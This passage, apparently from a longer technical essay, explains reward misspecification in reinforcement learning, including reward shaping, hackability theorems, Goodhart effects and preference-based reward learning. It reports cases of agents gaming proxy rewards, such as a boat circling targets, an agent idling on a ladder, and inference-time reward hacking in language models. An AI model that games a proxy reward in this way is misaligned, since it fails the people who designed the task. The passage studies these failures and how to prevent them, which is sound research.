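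Theorem 1 doesn't apply to the gridworld's reward vectors, though, because they can't be a blend of reward and value in the strict sense. A hungry agent that isn't thirsty is in a more valuable state the closer it gets to the food, but a reward vector doesn't depend on position. Marklund and colleagues accept that their definition is probably too strict for most real settings. The mechanism still carries over to the gridworld, where a small reward that the agent can collect all the time can outweigh a large one that it can collect only occasionally.

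The outcomes also differ when compared with doing nothing. In the three-state example, the trapped agent averages −1, which is worse than the 0 it would average if it never left the common state. In the gridworld, the agent that stays at the water gets no meals, the same as an agent that does nothing. This comparison matters more than the minus sign, because adding 1 to every reward in the three-state example would turn −1 into 0.

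In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) base a general scale on this comparison. Their baseline is the value the designer would get without deploying an agent. An agent that scores below the baseline is detrimental, and one that scores above it but below the best possible is only suboptimal. By this standard, the agent at the water is useless but not detrimental.

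A detrimental result may still be minor, as when a robot knocks over a vase. The scale therefore has a second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want, such as a Minecraft city turning into randomly placed blocks. The closer an agent's score is to that point, the more catastrophic the result. The 2025 paper has no such scale, and a "severely misaligned" policy there is merely one with the lowest possible score.

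The 2025 paper describes a hypothetical case with the same two properties, an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. In exposure therapy, patients practise resisting a compulsion, perhaps for a minute at first and then for longer. A cured patient stops coming, so the system gets no more reward from that patient. But it can get an uncured patient to hold out for a minute again and again. If the proxy rewards these short successes, the system may get the most reward by never moving on to longer ones. Marklund and colleagues say a developer would notice and fix this, but the next instrumental goal might then need another fix.

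### Learning the reward from people's choices

Designers who don't trust their own numbers can have a program infer the reward from people's choices. In the usual method, a person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. The program then fits a reward function r̂ on the assumption that the choice depends only on the total reward within each clip:

P(person picks clip 1) = σ(total r̂ in clip 1 − total r̂ in clip 2)

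The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%.

This assumption ignores what people expect to happen after the clip ends. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) use chess as an example in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. Someone who cares only about winning will still tend to prefer a clip where the agent captures the opponent's queen, because that makes a win more likely. In their model, people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value they assign to its final state.

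The 2025 paper shows what the usual method learns if people choose this way. Suppose two clips each show one step from the same starting state, one ending in state s₁ and the other in s₂. The reward of the starting state is the same in both clips, so it cancels out. The person's choice then depends on V(s₁) − V(s₂), but the program models it as depending on r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₂). The program can fit the choices perfectly by setting r̂ equal to V plus a constant.

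By Theorem 2, the program learns exactly this with unlimited data, as long as the comparisons connect all the states. The degree of conflation is then 1, the maximum. Collecting more choices doesn't help, because the problem is how the program interprets them.

Theorem 3 applies this to the three-state example. An agent that optimises the learned reward stays at the instrumental goal and averages −1 whenever

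M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²).

With ε = 0.01, this means any M above about 1.01. The terminal goal is worth visiting only if M is above 1, so the method fails in almost every case where the goal is worth visiting.

Both theorems describe an extreme case. Real clips are longer than one step, so the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value instead of pure value. Theorem 3 also assumes that people estimate values correctly. But Theorem 1 shows that a small share of value can be enough to cause the failure, and there is some evidence that people look ahead. Marklund and Van Roy cite 2017 experiments by Paul Christiano and colleagues in which the learned reward functions gave credit for future rewards.

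Marklund and Van Roy propose fitting two functions to the person's choices, one for reward and one for value. The captured queen should then count towards value, not reward. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this recovers the person's goals even if the person has false beliefs about the environment. But the 2025 paper warns that separating the two perfectly may be too difficult in practice.

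### A bicycle, a boat and a ladder

Examples of this failure are much older than the theorems. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to steer a bicycle towards a goal and rewarded it for getting closer. Marklund and colleagues recount that the agent learned to circle the goal at varying distances, earning reward each time it moved closer without ever reaching the goal.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case. An agent in a boat-racing game earned reward for hitting targets along the course. It learned to drive in circles and keep hitting the same targets, without finishing the race. DeepMind (2020) points out that the reward for targets had changed the optimal policy. Better learning would not have helped, as with the participant's agent that stayed at the water.

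Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found similar behaviour with rewards learned from people's choices, which the previous two cases did not use. They trained agents on nine Atari games using expert demonstrations and a reward model, a neural network fitted to choices between clips of about 1.7 seconds. In one test, they froze the reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse than agents whose reward model kept learning. Its reward from the model rose while its real score fell.

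In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to get to a key. The agent with the frozen reward model climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues present this as a case of conflation. The agent can't return to the goal after completing the level, but it can collect reward on the top rung indefinitely.

That description fits the behaviour, but human foresight may not have been the cause. Most of the choices in the study came from a program that compared clips by their actual game score, without looking ahead, and the frozen models apparently learned from those choices. Ibarz and colleagues suggest instead that the reward models were imprecise about when points arrive. A clip that ends with the agent getting the key also shows it climbing the ladder, so the model can assign some of the reward to the ladder. A better model of how people choose wouldn't prevent that.

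The human choices in the study caused related problems. The people who compared clips were told to judge only the outcome they could see, but in Pong and Breakout they still favored hitting the ball over scoring points. The agent could therefore sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In games that need a lot of exploration, they preferred clips where the agent seemed to head in a particular direction. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless movements.

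The agent kept exploiting the reward model only when that model was frozen. In the normal procedure, new clips were compared throughout training, so bad behaviour appeared in the clips and lost to better behaviour. This is good evidence that continued feedback helps in games where failure is easy to see. Such feedback offers less protection when a person can't recognise the problem from a short clip.

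### When rewarding progress does no harm

Rewarding a means often works well, as the small thirst penalty did in the best vector from the 2009 search. Even a program that wrongly treats human foresight as reward can produce a good agent, depending on the form of the foresight.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, assume that people judge each action by how it compares with the best action available. The measure of this is the optimal advantage,

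A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the quantity that Q-learning estimates. The best action has an advantage of 0, and all worse actions have a negative one. If people choose between clips this way, the usual method learns the advantage and treats it as a reward. Knox and colleagues prove that the exact advantage leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. In their tests, Q-learning also learned faster from it than from the true reward.

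The three-state example shows why advantage is safer than value. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent rewarded with relative value earns 18.6 for every step it stays at the instrumental goal. An agent rewarded with advantage loses 1.19 for every step it stays there and loses nothing by moving on. Both rewards contain the same knowledge about what lies ahead, but value depends on where the agent is, so the agent can collect it repeatedly by staying put. Because advantage scores the agent's next action, the agent loses reward when it stops making progress.

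A learned advantage function is never exact, and its errors can bring the trap back. Knox and colleagues tested this with simulated preferences in 1,080 runs across 90 small gridworlds. They compared agents that treated the learned function as a reward with agents that took the action with the highest learned advantage in each state. In most runs, the two kinds of agent did equally well.

They differed in 75 runs, and 73 of those matched a prediction based on loops, which are paths that return to their starting state. If some loop has a positive total reward, an agent that doesn't discount will repeat it forever, as in the "positive circuits" that Knox and Stone described. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will finish. A program generated the preferences from the advantage model, so these results support the account of loops but not the assumption about how people judge.

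In a task that never ends, the agent chooses between loops of behavior. It abandons the goal if a loop that leaves the goal out earns more proxy reward per step than the best loop that includes it. The boat circling its targets and the agent drinking at the water are both in such loops. The reward for the means doesn't have to be positive. Under [−1, 0, 1, 1], the agent stays at the water for a reward of 0 when the food is far away.

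A designer can reward progress safely if the agent can't gain more reward by repeating the same progress. The bicycle could collect reward by circling its goal because it lost less by riding away than it gained by coming back. If the loss had equaled the gain, a full circle would have earned no net reward. Potential-based shaping applies this rule to every loop in an environment.

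## Which changes to a reward leave the goal intact

Potential-based shaping is one of a few changes to a reward function that can't alter the optimal policy. Two simpler ones are adding the same number to every reward and multiplying every reward by a positive number. A run in the gridworld always lasts 200 steps, so adding 3 to each entry of the reward vector adds 600 to every policy's undiscounted return. Multiplying each entry by 3 triples every return. Both changes leave the policies ranked in the same order.

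A vector with a = b, c = d and c > a is the true metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], multiplied by c − a, with a then added to each entry. It therefore encodes the goal on every map and at every discount factor. The nine values that Booth and colleagues used in their larger experiment allow 6,561 vectors, but only 36 have this form.

Adding a constant is safe here because the agent can't make a run longer or shorter. Suppose instead that a run ends when the agent reaches a goal, with a reward of 10 for arriving and −1 for every other step. Adding 2 to every reward turns the −1 into +1, so an agent that doesn't discount future rewards does best by never arriving.

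The entries c and d don't have to be equal either, because only the average reward for a meal, 0.1c + 0.9d, affects the expected return. Under the vector [0, 0, −8, 2], a meal still earns 1 on average, and every policy has the same expected return as under the true metric. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls this kind of change a redistribution and proves that it can fail badly when the environment changes. If the chance of becoming thirsty rose to 0.2, a meal under [0, 0, −8, 2] would earn 0 on average, and above 0.2 the agent would do better to avoid food.

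### Potential-based shaping

None of these changes tells the agent anything about drinking. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to give such a hint safely. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state, and adds this reward whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward for moving to a state with a higher potential and loses it for moving back. Over a run that visits states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

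[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂), and so on down the line. After N steps, all that remains is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the task never ends and γ is below 1, the term with γᴺ shrinks to zero. Shaping then changes the return of every policy by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. The ranking of the policies doesn't change, so the optimal policy stays optimal.

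For a hint about drinking, let Φ be k when the agent is not thirsty and 0 when it is.

| What happens to the agent | Shaping reward | With k = 1 and γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| It quenches its thirst | γk | +0.99 |
| It becomes thirsty | −k | −1 |
| It remains not thirsty | −(1 − γ)k | −0.01 |
| It remains thirsty | 0 | 0 |

A thirsty agent that drinks and then stays at the water gets 0.99 for the first drink and loses 0.01 on every later step. After discounting, those losses add up to 0.99, so the agent's total is zero. A flat reward of 1 for every step without thirst would earn the same agent 100. With food 16 steps away, a flat reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged only up to about 0.17, while k can be any size.

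A reward vector [a, b, c, d] cannot express this hint, because it gives the same reward, b, whenever the agent is hungry but not thirsty. The hint gives +0.99 in that state if the agent was thirsty a step earlier and −0.01 if it wasn't. The practitioners in the study by Booth and colleagues therefore could not have used potential-based shaping.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a loop can earn some shaping reward, so the theorem is described slightly wrongly when people say it shows that a loop earns none. For example, let Φ be −k when the agent is thirsty and 0 otherwise. An agent that remains thirsty then collects a small positive reward, (1 − γ)k, on every step. It still gains nothing overall, because it lost γk when it became thirsty, and the small rewards, once discounted, never add up to more than that loss.

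The hint's effect also fades as the agent learns. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a Q-learning agent with shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping whose table starts with the potentials already in it. In the gridworld, the hint is equivalent to starting every entry for a state without thirst at k, a first guess that experience gradually overwrites.

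The best first guess for Φ is the optimal value function V. Klassen (2016) notes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the theorem, that this choice makes learning easy. The shaped reward for an action is then r + γV(s′) − V(s), which on average equals the optimal advantage. This is why an agent can, as Knox and colleagues found, treat the exact advantage as a reward without harm.

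Designers don't know V in advance, so Ng and colleagues built potentials from rough estimates, such as the distance to the goal or the number of subgoals completed. In the gridworld, a potential could rise as the agent gets closer to the water when it is thirsty, or to the food when it isn't.

### The end of a run, and other exceptions

The term γᴺΦ(s_N) can change which behavior scores best when a run actually ends after N steps, because the final state depends on what the agent did. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two end states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Shaping makes the first score higher than the second for any γ above about 0.1.

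Grześ's remedy is to set the potential of the last state in every run to zero, including runs that stop after a fixed number of steps. The final step then subtracts any potential the agent has built up from its reward.

The size of this effect in the gridworld depends on k. An agent that stays at the water always finishes without thirst, so it keeps all of k if the designer forgets the correction. With food 16 steps away, an agent that travels between the two finishes thirsty about 48% of the time but eats about 19 meals, so without discounting, k would have to exceed about 40 before staying at the water earned more. The problem disappears if the learning algorithm treats the task as endless and step 200 as an interruption.

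Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Apart from positive rescaling, any change that isn't potential-based will alter the optimal policy in some environment. A designer who knows the environment has more freedom. For example, the thirst penalty of 0.04 in the best vector from the 2009 search is safe on these grids but would fail on a much larger one.

Some researchers have tried to make arbitrary hints safe, so that adding them doesn't change the optimal policy. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 method for converting any added reward into a potential-based one. Seven years later, researchers found that the method changes the optimal policy in some cases, and they proposed shrinking the added reward to zero by the end of training. A designer could do that with a flat reward for not being thirsty, provided the agent has enough training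 left to unlearn staying at the water.

### Why two different rewards almost always disagree

All the changes so far keep all policies in the same order, which is more than a designer needs. A proxy that is coarser than the true metric might be enough. It would treat some different policies as equal but never rank a worse policy above a better one.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when that is possible. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected return of policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

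J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two reward functions are unhackable on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another never raises the return on one reward while lowering it on the other. A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy in the set the same return, and two reward functions are equivalent if they rank the policies in the same order by return. The main theorem is that if the set of policies contains an open set, any two non-trivial reward functions that are unhackable on the full set are also equivalent on it.

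A set is open if you can move a little in every direction from any point in it and still be inside the set. The set of all policies contains an open set, because an agent can always shift its probabilities slightly. So no coarser but safe proxy exists for the set of all policies.

A policy's expected return is linear in its visit counts, the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. The return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by its reward. If each policy is a point on a map, with its visit counts as coordinates, a reward function is like a flat, tilted surface over the map, with the same uphill direction everywhere. When two surfaces tilt in different directions, some step goes uphill on one and downhill on the other. If the agent has room to move in every direction, it can therefore change its policy in a way that raises the return under one reward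 function and lowers it under the other.

Skalse and colleagues show that the same result holds for the set of all policies that score within any fixed distance of the best, and for the set of almost deterministic policies, because both sets still allow small changes to a policy.

In the gridworld, every reward vector with a nonzero thirst penalty is hackable with respect to the true metric. An agent that stays at the water eats less than one that is thirsty nearly all the time but manages a meal every thousand steps or so. But the thirsty agent's average reward is close to a, while the agent at the water gets b, so under any positive thirst penalty the agent at the water scores higher once the meals are rare enough. If the penalty is negative, an agent that never drinks outscores one that spends most of its time at the water and occasionally eats. Only vectors with a = b are not hackable,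 and if a meal earns more than going hungry, they rank all policies exactly as the true metric does.

This applies even to [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5], the best vector from the 2009 search. Suppose food is 9 steps away and the agent has just had a drink. If it goes to the food and never drinks again, it eats about 4 meals in 200 steps and its return is about −7.5. If it stays at the water, it eats nothing and its return is −2. The vector therefore ranks staying at the water higher, even though the agent eats nothing there. This hardly matters, because the optimal policy travels back and forth, which scores far higher than either.

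So calling a reward hackable is a very weak criticism. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable pair is far from guaranteed to cause hacking. Marklund and colleagues add that hackability does not determine whether the resulting policy is good or bad, let alone catastrophic. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to ordinary use. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and counts a proxy as hacked only if optimising it leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy gets. By that definition, the 2009 vector is not hacked on these grids.

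### Small sets of policies

The theorem relies on policies that can vary continuously, so it may not hold for a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean, where each clean room is worth 1 to the robot's owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because leaving out the kitchen can create ties but can't reverse any ranking. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, which are worth more to the owner.

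The safe proxy stops being safe if the robot can act at random. One robot might clean only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. Their proxy scores are 1 and 0.5, but their true scores are 1 and 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues also proved that any finite set of policies with at least two different sets of visit counts has a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition by requiring that the visit counts not all lie on one line. If they do, every reward function rises along the line, falls along it or is flat, so a non-trivial proxy must either rank the policies as the true reward does or reverse that ranking. An agent that could only stay or travel would be in this position. The same paper proves a similar impossibility result for agents that plan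 with an inaccurate model of their environment, but found no matching guarantee for finite sets in that case.

These results are about whether a safe proxy exists. A designer who writes down four plausible reward values has no reason to expect them to make a safe proxy.

### Why more training can first help and then hurt

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In reinforcement learning, it usually refers to a pattern in which optimising a proxy raises the true reward up to a point and then lowers it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues explain this pattern in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) using the same map of visit counts.

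The possible policies fill a shape with flat sides and corners, and each corner is a deterministic policy. An agent that starts inside the shape and improves its proxy return as steeply as possible moves in a straight line. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, the true return rises too. When the agent reaches a side of the shape, it has to turn and follow that side in whichever direction still raises the proxy return, which may lower the true return.

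The gridworld shows this with two coordinates, the number of meals and the number of steps spent both hungry and thirsty. In one example, the vector is [−1, 0, 1, 1], food is 9 steps away, and the policies are limited to mixtures of three.

| Policy | Steps hungry and thirsty, of 200 | Meals | Undiscounted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never drink | 200 | 0 | −200 |
| Travel | 79 | 45 | −33 |
| Toss a coin: half the time travelling, half at the water | 39 | 23 | −17 |
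| Stay at the water | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An untrained agent seldom manages to drink, so it starts near the top row. As it learns, it spends less time thirsty and eats more, until it travels all the time. It can't eat more after that, but it can still raise its return by making fewer trips, because each meal it gives up saves about 1.7 thirsty steps. As its meals fall from 45 to none, its return rises from −33 to 0.

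With food 3 steps away, giving up a meal saves the agent only 0.4 thirsty steps, so it stays at the travelling corner and the true metric never falls. Both maps have the same proxy and the same goal, and differ only in the shape of the set of possible policies.

Real learning algorithms follow a rougher path than this. To see how common the pattern is, Karwowski and colleagues generated small environments of four kinds, including gridworlds, with random pairs of true and proxy rewards at varying distances from each other. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward fell after its peak. This figure depends on how they drew the rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often a designer's reward will lead to such a drop. The drop was less likely when the two rewards were close together.

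They also worked out when to stop training if the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Training should stop when the gain in proxy return per unit of distance moved on the map drops below sin(θ) times the length of the proxy's reward vector, measured on the same map. Until then, the true reward can't be falling.

In the two-coordinate example, measured per step, the gain is about 1.29 on the way from never drinking to travelling and 0.37 on the way from travelling to the water. The true angle is 45 degrees, which puts the threshold at exactly 1, so the agent stops at the travelling corner, where it eats the most. A designer who could only be sure that the angle was below 70 degrees would have a threshold of 1.33, and would stop the agent before it learned to travel at all. (The paper uses one coordinate for each pair of state and action, so its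 angles would differ from these.)

In the experiments, stopping early prevented every drop in the true reward but gave up between 10% and 44% of that reward on average, depending on the environment. The method also requires a bound on the angle, and a designer who knew the angle well would already know a lot about the true reward.

### Newer theorems about imperfect rewards

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) presents the rise and fall of the true reward as a theorem. As a language model's answers shift towards those with higher proxy scores, the true reward should either move in one direction throughout or change direction exactly once. The paper assumes only that the true reward is bounded, which doesn't seem to be enough. Suppose four answers have proxy scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and true rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1. If optimisation moves most of the probability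 from each answer to the next in turn, the true reward rises, falls and rises again. It is still reasonable to expect a single turning point when the proxy is roughly right except at the top of its range.

Another approach limits how far the agent can move from a starting policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) assumes that, for any policy at distance d from the start, the proxy's error is at most ε(d), where ε never decreases. The proxy therefore overestimates the reward of any policy within distance D by at most ε(D). This supports the common practice of keeping a trained model close to the original. But the bound is weak if ε is large, and the paper leaves finding ε for a real proxy to experiment.

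*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows that, under its assumptions, the optimal policy for a proxy repaired by its method does at least as well on the true reward as the reference policy. This rules out hacking as *Correlated Proxies* defines it, but doesn't guarantee the best behaviour.

A reward can also do harm without being meaningfully hackable. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. With these methods, learning can stall near a bad output whose proxy reward is mediocre but above the agent's current average, even when the best output has the highest proxy reward. Something very similar happened with [−0.05, 0.2, 1.0, 1.0], a sound reward under which trained agents ate only 1.6 meals per run. Staying at the water earns more than an untrained agent gets but less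 than travelling. Those agents learned tables of values, however, so the paper's theorem doesn't cover them.

### Goals that no reward function can express

All of this assumes that some reward function captures the goal. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be represented as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found goals that no reward can capture if it depends only on the current step. In one, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Any reward that makes "always left" and "always right" both optimal makes left and right equally good in every cell, so an agent that switches between them is optimal too.

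We can invent a similar goal for the hungry-thirsty gridworld. Suppose two routes connect food and water, and the designer wants the agent to return by the same route it took out. If taking the left route both ways is optimal, and so is taking the right route both ways, then neither route is better in either direction, so going out by the left and back by the right is just as good.

Abel and colleagues give an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward function for a given goal and environment, or shows that none exists. They also prove that a goal can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This problem does not arise in the gridworld, where [0, 0, 1, 1] works in every layout.

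Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals pass. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, which are records of everything that happened in a run, and between lotteries over histories. A reward that depends only on the current step can express the goal if and only if the preference satisfies five conditions:

1. Completeness: for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
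2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
4. Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(t), which depends only on t.

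The first four are the standard conditions for expected utility, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. With u for the value of a history or lottery, the new one is

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

The factor γ(t) plays the part of the discount factor, except that it may vary from step to step.

The goal of eating as often as possible satisfies all five conditions. An extra meal at the start adds one to the count of any history, so the differences between histories stay the same and γ(t) is 1. The goal of eating at least twice fails the fifth condition. Histories with no meals and with one meal are equally bad, but if a meal is added to the start of each, only the second history succeeds. No factor can turn a difference of zero into a difference of one. The designer can repair this by adding the number of meals so far to the state. Abel and colleagues' example with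 two acceptable combinations of actions fails the same condition, and a richer state repairs it too.

Limits on averages are harder to accommodate. Suppose the designer wants as many meals as possible but requires that the agent be thirsty on no more than a quarter of its steps, on average. With food 9 steps away, an agent that travels is thirsty about 42% of the time, so staying at the water is better. Independence requires that this preference hold when each policy is mixed equally with staying at the water. Mixing staying with itself changes nothing. But an agent that mixes travelling with staying is thirsty only 21% of the time and eats about 23 meals, so the preference reverses. No reward vector can make that mixture better than both of its ingredients, because its average reward always lies between theirs.

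Completeness also excludes goals that involve values with no common scale, or options that can't be compared at all. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to give up these goals. A designer who can't say how many meals would make up for an hour of thirst still has to put a number on that trade-off in the reward function.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) argues that the popularity of reward functions may owe more to how easily algorithms can use them than to what they can express, since a reward for each step fits the standard methods for planning and learning. It also describes newer methods that keep a running total as part of the state, which lets a designer ask for a total within a certain range instead of the highest possible total.

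## Checking a reward and inferring the goal behind it

The theorems about shaping and hackability compare a proxy with the true reward, which a designer usually can't write down. But the designer or someone else who knows the task can often watch two runs and pick the better one. Most practical remedies for badly written rewards rely on such judgements.

### Comparing two rankings

In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues turned these judgements into a score for reward functions, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). A person ranks a set of behaviours from best to worst. A program then ranks the same behaviours by expected return, using the reward function and discount factor under test. TAC measures how well the two rankings agree, using Kendall's τ-b, the same correlation from −1 to 1 that Booth and colleagues used to compare learning contexts:

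TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward function, and Y is the number that tie only in the person's ranking. None of these numbers includes pairs that tie in both rankings.

This example uses the vector [−1, 0, 1, 1] and three behaviours, with the undiscounted 200-step returns calculated earlier. The person cares only about meals.

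| Behaviour | Person's ranking | Return, food 9 steps away | Return, food 3 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel between food and water | Best | −33 | +63 |
| Stay at the water | Tied for worst | 0 | 0 |
| Wander thirsty without eating | Tied for worst | −200 | −200 |

With food 9 steps away, the reward function correctly ranks travelling above wandering but wrongly ranks staying above travelling. It also separates staying and wandering, which the person ties. So P = 1, Q = 1, X = 0 and Y = 1, and the score is 0. With food 3 steps away, both of the person's preferences hold, so P = 2 and Q = 0, and the score is 2/√(2 × 3), or about 0.82. The true metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], ties the same two behaviours as the person and scores 1.

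The vector is valid at 3 steps, but it loses 0.18 because it ranks one way of going hungry above another. That ranking has no effect on the best policy, so a score below 1 doesn't prove that a reward is invalid.

A reward function can also score fairly high and still have a serious fault. Suppose the person also ranks eight half-trained agents whose behaviour falls between wandering and travelling. With food 9 steps away, the reward function orders these agents correctly among themselves, and its score rises from 0 to 0.66, but its optimal policy still never eats. In a similar driving example from Muslimani and colleagues, a reward function agrees with a person on five of six pairs, for a score of 0.67, but in the sixth it ranks a car that crashes on one trip in ten above a parked car.

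The score therefore depends heavily on which behaviours the person ranks, and Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing ones that differ in kind. They also prove that rescaling a reward, shifting it or adding potential-based shaping doesn't change TAC, as long as the task never ends and all the behaviours start in the same way. TAC measures whether a reward function ranks behaviours correctly, not how easily an agent can learn from it. For example, the vectors [0, 0, 1, 1] and [−0.5, −0.5, 10, 10] differ only by rescaling and shifting, so they get the same score, even though A2C agents learned well from the first and badly from the second.

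### Does the score help designers?

Muslimani and colleagues tested TAC on 11 practitioners in the hungry-thirsty gridworld. The participants watched clips of 12 runs that an expert had supposedly ranked, then chose between pairs of reward vectors. A vector counted as better if agents trained on it ate more. Participants picked the better vector 65% of the time when they saw only the vectors, 93% when they also saw each vector's TAC, and 95% when they saw a plot of the two rankings as well. With only the vectors, six of the 11 did no better than chance, while three made no mistakes.

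However, the researchers ranked the runs by the true metric, the number of meals, instead of having an expert rank them. The study therefore tests whether practitioners can use a correct ranking, but not whether a person can supply one. It also leaves out the time that ranking takes.

Rejecting the vector that gave a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would have worked about as well as TAC. In 11 of the 12 pairs, exactly one vector did this, and it was always the worse one. But a designer can use TAC without knowing such a rule. The 12 runs, however, came from half-trained agents that were learning from the true metric, and every run included at least one meal. Adding a run in which the agent stays at the water would help a designer detect that behavior.

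In their 2026 study with the simulated spacecraft, Muslimani and colleagues used human judgements. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of clips, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. Both groups of participants could see the return of each clip, but only one group also saw the TAC score. The agents of the six people in that group reached the landing pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the agents of the five people without TAC.

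The difference was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), but a two-sided test would give about 0.08. The result is promising but far from certain. The score also saved little work. Participants who had it adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it.

### Letting a program raise the score

Because the adjusting took so long, Muslimani and colleagues also had a program choose the weights. TAC itself is hard to optimise, since a small change in a weight usually leaves the order of every pair the same. They replaced it with a smooth version called Soft-TAC:

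Soft-TAC = average over pairs of y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two runs, and y is 1 if the person prefers run 1 and −1 if they prefer run 2. The function tanh turns any difference into a number between −1 and 1. As α grows, each pair contributes almost exactly 1 or −1, and the average approaches TAC.

When the current reward function gets a pair badly wrong, the usual way of learning a reward from choices gives that pair a large influence on the weights. Soft-TAC gives it almost none, because tanh is nearly flat there. This protects the weights from a person's mistakes, but a correct judgement about an unusual failure may also lose its influence.

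The paper proves that with error-free choices and a very large α, the reward functions with the best Soft-TAC are exactly those that agree with every choice, if any such function is available. The theorem doesn't cover runs that nobody compared, so in the gridworld a reward learned from choices at 3 steps could still fail at 9 steps.

In the spacecraft task, agents trained on the Soft-TAC reward landed on the pad in 70% of attempts, compared with 50% for the usual method, a difference that could easily be chance. Agents trained on the task's standard reward landed there in 100%. In a hopping-robot task, agents scored about 1,011 with the Soft-TAC reward, 991 with the usual method and 2,540 with the standard reward. Soft-TAC did clearly better in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where its reward produced average laps of 271 seconds, compared with 278 for the usual method and 276 for the default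 reward. In that test, the researchers generated the preferences from lap times.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Ranking runs can expose a fault only in situations somebody has thought to include. A designer who has tried only adjacent corners has no runs from opposite corners to rank. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a method that accounts for this limit. The agent treats the written reward as evidence about the designer's goal, not as a definition of it, and interprets that evidence in light of the environment the designer had in mind.

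The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they are designing for. In symbols,

P(written reward | goal) ∝ exp(β · U)

where U is how well the resulting behaviour serves the goal in that environment, and β sets how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible goal:

P(goal | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | goal) · P(goal)

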